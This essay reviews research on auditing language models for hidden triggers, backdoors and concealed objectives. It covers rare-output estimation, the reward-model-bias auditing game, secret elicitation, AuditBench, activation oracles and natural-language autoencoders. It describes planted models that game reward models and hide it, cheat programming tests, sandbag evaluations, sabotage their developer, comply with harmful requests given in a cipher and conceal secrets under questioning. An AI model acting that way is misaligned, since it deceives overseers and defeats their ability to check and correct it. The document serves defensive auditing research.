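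Knowing where bad entries could be helps more than a larger sample. If the developer is worried about pathogens and only 20,000 keys concern them, the developer can check all 20,000 and skip the rest. This works only if the checks would reveal a bad entry. Dai and colleagues found that a model can answer direct questions about facts it can't use in longer chains of reasoning, and that after unlearning it may fail direct questions about facts it still stores.

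### A lock without its key

A hidden trigger is an input that makes a model do something it otherwise never does. In a lookup table, it would be one entry, with the trigger as the key and the behaviour as the value.

Password checking shows how much one can learn about such an entry from the mechanism alone. A well-designed login program puts the password through a function that nobody knows a practical way to reverse, and stores the result instead of the password. When someone types a password, the program applies the same function and compares the results. Anyone who reads the code can see that there is a check and what the program does when it succeeds, but they can't work out the password. If the password is a random string of 256 bits, there are about 10^77 possibilities to try.

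A developer who found a check like this in a model might not need the key. Knowing that the check exists and what it releases is enough reason to remove it or withhold the model, so this goal needs only the value from the entry. But if whoever planted the trigger had encrypted the hidden behaviour with the password, the developer might not be able to recover even the value, because the code would show that something was encrypted but not what it was.

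Trained networks are far harder to read than login programs. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls training can plant a trigger in some kinds of network that is undetectable by any efficient test, even one with access to the weights. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that there are "existence proofs" of deception that nobody can decode, but says there are also more or less certain existence proofs of techniques that catch it. On this view, the practical question is whether the deception or the techniques will come first, and whether screening will take few enough resources to be practical.

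The trigger could also be something other than a secret phrase, such as the date. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could write prompts that mention 2032, but a capable model might notice that other evidence points to an earlier year.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

ARC's response is to estimate the probability of a harmful output without having to find an input that causes it. The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. That doesn't help if the search fails, and ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses deceptive models as a particularly dangerous case. The quantity to estimate is

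the probability that M(x) has the harmful property, when x comes from the distribution D

where M is the model and D is a precise description of how often each input occurs.

Running the model on n random inputs works only if this probability is larger than about 1/n. Otherwise the sample almost always contains no failures, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for better methods using transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs by simple rules, such as drawing tokens according to their frequency in Python code. Each method had to estimate how often the model would rate a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and established the true rates with about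 4.3 billion runs of the model, while limiting each method to 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output normally occurs once in a million inputs, and the researchers choose inputs so that it occurs once in ten. If every input that causes the output has become 100,000 times more likely, they count each occurrence as 1/100,000 of an ordinary one, and the average returns to one in a million. The researchers decided which inputs to favour by using gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the target's score.

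Their other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find an input that causes the output. In its best version, the researchers recorded the model's final vector for each of 65,536 inputs and split each vector into two parts that were uncorrelated across the inputs. They then combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which produced about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

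Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the output, so it fails when those inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit value like the one a login program might store. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 1 in 2^256 for the chance that a random input does so.

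The same reasoning gives the chance that a random input opens a password gate, and it doesn't require knowing the password. By itself, that chance doesn't show that the model is safe, because the person who planted the gate doesn't choose inputs at random. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input in deployment at least a tiny probability, then checking whether the probability of a catastrophe is above zero. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. For a 256-bit password, the method would have to distinguish a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷ from zero, but the rarest outputs in the experiments had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹.

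The experiments were also simpler than the real problem because the input tokens were independent of one another and each output was a single token, which a developer could easily block. Harmful behaviour in practice would more likely involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that one can still define such behaviour formally, for instance by prompting another model to judge whether a piece of code contains bugs and counting how often it outputs "yes".

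Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, the search for inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. They also found that activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, because parts of a vector can be uncorrelated without being independent. They object that Wu and Hilton, before scoring the methods, adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in deployment.

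Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. The method starts with a population of the model's final vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It doesn't need to find an input, but it has to assume which vectors the model is likely to produce, so its accuracy depends on that assumption. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it was more accurate than activation extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it errs on the high side. Someone looking for a hidden trigger would probably prefer activation extrapolation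 and accept more false alarms.

These methods still begin by running the model on a sample of inputs. If none of the inputs activates the trigger, the recorded vectors may contain no sign of it. ARC wants to avoid relying on samples altogether. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists inferences that a suitable method must never make, such as concluding that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples. A model with a hidden trigger could easily pass both tests.

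ARC's method for wide random networks meets this standard by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any particular input. ARC reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, but these networks have random weights and so contain no triggers.

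Trained networks are much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says the plan to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment is an ambitious bet. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate of this kind that even matched random sampling. The 10-terabyte model has more than 11 billion times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

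## Finding hidden objectives: what auditors had to know

Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it, by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to investigate. How much the auditors need to find out depends on the form of the objective. A model that flatters every user shows this habit in almost any conversation, while a hidden trigger is more like a single stored fact. In the best-known test, the objective was a short rule that used a long list.

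### A rule with 52 entries

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Four teams investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a person. If it gives high scores to behavior people don't want, the language model can learn that behavior. The researchers trained their model on documents describing 52 reward model biases. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and to answers about sport that ask which teams the user supports, but lower scores to health advice that suggests seeing a doctor.

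The 52 biases amount to a small lookup table, with situations as keys and behaviours as values. Nothing about a recipe implies chocolate, and knowing the entry for recipes doesn't help anyone guess the entry for sport. The model uses the table because its objective is to do whatever reward models score highly. An auditor who knows only this objective can explain the chocolate in a salad dressing after seeing it, but couldn't have predicted it. With only the list of biases, the auditor could predict the chocolate but might take it for one of 52 unrelated quirks.

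After the documents, Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a copy from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. They replaced this second stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. An answer's score was the number of biases that were relevant to it and that it followed. They used 46 biases in this stage and held out five. (The remaining one is presumably the bias against answers that admit to flaws in training, which they used in a final stage to teach concealment.)

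DPO also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. The model had been trained on descriptions of these biases but not on exploiting them. If DPO had only strengthened each bias separately, training on the other 46 should have had little effect on these five, so the model had probably learned something like the rule.

The training method mattered. When the researchers simply trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more than before and the held-out ones less. Their filter may have let through some answers that ignored a relevant held-out bias, and imitating those answers teaches a model to ignore the bias. DPO avoids this because it learns only from the difference between two answers. Models that learn from the same list of biases can therefore differ in whether they have a rule that covers the whole list.

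In another experiment, the researchers supplied a new entry by putting a news article in the prompt. The article described a preference, such as one for bullet points, and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that follows the rule should adopt the preference more readily when it is attributed to a reward model. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over training in the original model, which Marks and colleagues built on a version of Claude Haiku. In the Llama copy, the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

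Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a part of the Llama copy that all the biases shared. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that was active when the model recommended films, urged people to vote, wrote numbers with needless decimal places or put a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about the biases. One would expect this if many entries share a mechanism. But in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who found it might not know what it meant. The researchers found it by looking at prompts from the training data, and they don't know whether it would have helped an auditing team.

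### How auditors reached the rule

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. To win, a team had to work out the objective, which didn't require knowing all 52 biases.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If ten agents each had an independent 13 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the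 time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Interpretability and searching the training data were the most important tools. In one of Anthropic's examples, interpretability suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. An auditor can collect a few such behaviors this way and then look for what they have in common.

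Searching the training data is more direct. The documents describe the biases as reward model preferences, so an auditor who notices the chocolate and searches for it may find the rule written down, along with more of the list. The interpretability work in the original game also used these documents, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on them. So these successes don't show that auditors could have found the rule from the network alone. An objective that arose by accident would probably have no document explaining it.

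Some methods require only that the auditor can choose the model's input and read its output. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. In third-person sampling, the model completes a text about an assistant with strange habits. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of samples from the first method and 11.4 per cent from the second revealed something about the reward-model biases. If samples are independent, an auditor would need about 250 from the first method or 25 from the second for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one revealing sample. But both methods almost always failed on the Llama copy after its training in concealment. How well they work depends on how thoroughly someone has trained the model to resist them, which an auditor wouldn't know.

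### Entries without the rule

An auditor can also find many entries but miss the rule. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. They first made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter across all the versions so that each would describe its own behaviour when the adapter was added. They hoped the adapter would also work on models whose behaviour nobody had described.

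They added the adapter to the Llama copy and asked 100 general questions. The answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, up from two without the adapter, and one of the 16 was a held-out bias. But the model's objective of getting high scores from reward models never appeared in the answers. This may be partly because the researchers had trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model.

Whether 16 entries are enough to work out the rule depends on the auditor. Chocolate, voting and decimal places have no obvious theme. An auditor who knows about reward models and suspects that the audited model exploits them could make sense of the list much sooner than one who doesn't.

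For some purposes, knowing the entry's value is enough. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answered harmful requests written in a particular cipher and otherwise behaved normally. The adapter and a program that summarised its output produced five guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 57.8 per cent of runs, and the method identified the hidden behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models. The descriptions said that the model complied with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. As with a password check, the auditors learned what the hidden entry released but not its key. The attack worked for any harmful request in the cipher, so it was much broader than a trigger that responds to one phrase.

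The adapter can turn into a lookup table. *WaXup* (2026) reports that after 300 steps of ordinary training, an adapter had seen each of its 520 training models about 18 times and was quickly memorising them. It could then give the right description for a familiar model without having learned to describe a new one. Averaging the weights of several models to create new training examples reduced the memorising. As the share of averaged models rose from 25 to 75 per cent, the adapter got steadily better at describing models it hadn't seen.

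### Asking for a secret

Some hidden knowledge is a single fact with no underlying rule. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another tailored its advice to a woman, or in a second version to a man, but claimed not to know the user's gender. A third followed instructions written in base64 and refused to reveal them.

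A smaller language model played the auditor. The most successful method was to write the beginning of the audited model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a version of user persona sampling succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and the encoded instructions. The auditor had to know what to ask. The researchers told it what kind of secret each model had, and for gender there were only two possible answers. The auditor did not need the training data or need to know how the model stored the secret. In lookup table terms, it already had the key and needed to get past the model's refusal to give the value.

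Tools that read the model's internal states helped less. The model can refuse a direct request for the secret without first retrieving it, so its activations may contain nothing about the secret. This was a particular problem for the secret word. Unlike weights, activations mostly show what the model is using at that moment, so an auditor who reads them still has to find an input that makes the model use the entry.

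*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. The researchers rescale each recorded activation vector to the length of the oracle's own vector at a placeholder token, then add the two. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive, or which words come before or after the text that produced the activations. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret.

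Even so, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. For encoded instructions, the rates were 59 and 52 per cent. The user doesn't need to understand how the model retrieves the secret, because the oracle has learned to translate activations in general. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with two of the standard training sets and proposes using activations from several layers and token positions.

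### Behaviour that depends on the user

Most of these experiments involve only a few secrets or one unusual model. AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained four versions of a model for each. They taught each version the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train it to conceal the behaviour. Before the concealment training, models taught with documents revealed the behaviour in about 51 per cent of their answers to a set of test prompts, and models taught with conversations did so in about 9 per cent. The stronger concealment method reduced these figures to about 2 and 1 per cent.

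An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of its guesses was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
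| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used a helper model to write many different prompts and collect the answers. They required no knowledge of the audited model's internal workings and succeeded because they tried a wide range of inputs. Agents without a helper often used the same methods poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it.

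Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reached 59 per cent on the same models. They report 53 per cent for the next-best method, but the AuditBench paper now reports 58 per cent for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

A behaviour that affected nearly every answer, such as flattery, was easy to find by talking to the model. Other behaviours appeared only in certain situations. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this, and none of the tools for reading internal states helped. With user persona sampling and a helper model, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker concealment training.

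When the model had to write the user's messages, it often wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had featured such people. This is slightly surprising for the version trained on conversations, since the researchers had trained it only on the assistant's side of each conversation. The clue led the agent to try out different kinds of user, and it saw the favouritism. An auditor can therefore sometimes recover part of the training data from the model and use it to decide which entries to check.

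This is encouraging for finding objectives with a rare trigger, but the trigger was common in training, where half of the example conversations demonstrated the planted behaviour. A secret phrase that appeared in a handful of examples among millions would be much less likely to turn up in a few hundred samples, so its absence from them would be little evidence that it didn't exist.

Reading activations worked better for a model trained to express scepticism about AI regulation. For the version trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, eight using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. These tools recorded activations on 50 general prompts, so the activations contained signs of the behaviour before any prompt had mentioned regulation. Training a model on a narrow subject can leave traces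 of that subject in its activations on almost any prompt, so an auditor doesn't always need to find the right prompt before the activations contain anything useful.

But the success didn't carry over to harder cases. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent do worse. Agents also sometimes missed the answer even when a tool gave them relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for that kind of cheating.

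### Turning activations into text

Activation oracles answer the questions an auditor thinks of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't need a question. One language model turns an activation vector into a short passage of text, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

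share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average vector)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pair first learns from summaries of the text that produced each vector, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, since any code that the second model could decode would satisfy it. Starting from summaries and penalizing too much drift keeps the text readable. The researchers tested whether the text also describes something the model uses. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a line that completed a rhyme with "rabbit", the text mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the text to mice, converted the original and edited texts back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations.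 About half the time, the model wrote a line that fitted the change.

They then gave this tool to agents investigating the model from the 2025 auditing game. These agents were better than baseline agents at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour, and could succeed without the training data, which the researchers hadn't used to train the tool either. Compared with the earlier results, this is better evidence that auditors can find a rule without a list of entries or a document stating the rule. The agents needed only a readable description of what was active while the network used the biases, not an account of how it stored them.

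The descriptions contain errors. If a text refers to a royal dynasty, the tool may wrongly report that it mentions a particular king. The general subject is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The tool is therefore better for finding a theme, such as a model's focus on its reward, than for identifying exact entries.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better auditing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, the influence of a misleading hint on an answer, and facts that a model had made up. All their measures improved early in training, but some later got worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a claim in the text can matter a great deal for reconstructing a vector even when the model is not very sensitive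 to what the claim describes.

Descriptions of every token would be far too much to read, but auditors may not need them all. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied 4.7 million descriptions from cases of concealment and of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. On three of four data sets, describing 5 per cent of the tokens was nearly as likely to reveal the threat as describing all of them. Choosing tokens by their place in the structure of the conversation usually worked better than choosing them based on the model's computations. The auditor still needs a conversation in which the threat is present.

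### Audits of models before release

Anthropic has used several of these methods on its own models. It used auditing agents to look for scheming, self-preservation and awareness of being tested for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which report on each model's testing at release. In early 2026, its researchers used text descriptions of activations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

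Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. By examining a few conversations, they found a cause that applied to many. But the search was fairly easy to start, because the model had already behaved strangely and they knew which conversations to examine.

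The descriptions also showed signs that Claude sometimes suspected a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check this directly, because nobody knows what the model believed. However, the signs were more common in test conversations than in real use, and less common when they rewrote a test to be more realistic. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, auditors used the same method and found reasoning about grading that the model had not put into words during training. Both findings are patterns of behaviour across many inputs, and they don't rule out another objective that never became active in the conversations the auditors examined.

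Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on models whose behaviour they had planted. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic and did not accuse two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, so the result is much weaker evidence that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage or waits for a rare opportunity.

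### Planted objectives and accidental ones

Nearly all the success rates come from objectives that researchers put into a model on purpose, usually with brief extra training on a narrow subject. This can make the objectives unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model on little besides the word, and tools for reading activations were very effective. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools lost this advantage, and almost every method failed when the auditor asked for the word directly.

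Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about AuditBench. An objective that develops over months of ordinary training may involve many more parts of the network and leave a less distinctive trace. It could still be easier to notice in other ways, because auditors have more chances to see an objective in action when it affects much of what a model does.

Comparing a model with its version from before training can help isolate a planted objective. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give risky financial advice or bad medical advice, then subtracted the original model's activations from the trained models' activations on the same harmless prompt. Given only the difference, the oracle could often identify the subject of the extra training. A developer also has earlier versions of its own models, but months of training change so much that the difference between two versions would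 contain far more than one objective.

Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter in a more realistic case, where the behaviour was already present in the model they started from. They trained an adapter on new versions of each of two AuditBench models, without teaching it to report the original behaviour. It described that behaviour in 8 per cent of answers for one model and 10 per cent for the other. When they added the behaviour only after training the adapter, the rates were 22 and 26 per cent. Without an adapter, neither model ever revealed the behaviour, even under hostile questioning. The method therefore still works when the starting model already has the objective, but less well.

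Deliberate underperformance is also hard to detect. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a team trained models to do badly in tests of their abilities, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described two of these models as deliberately underperforming in some way in 33.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other hidden behaviours. The difference could prompt an auditor to look more closely, but the descriptions didn't match what the models had learned to do.
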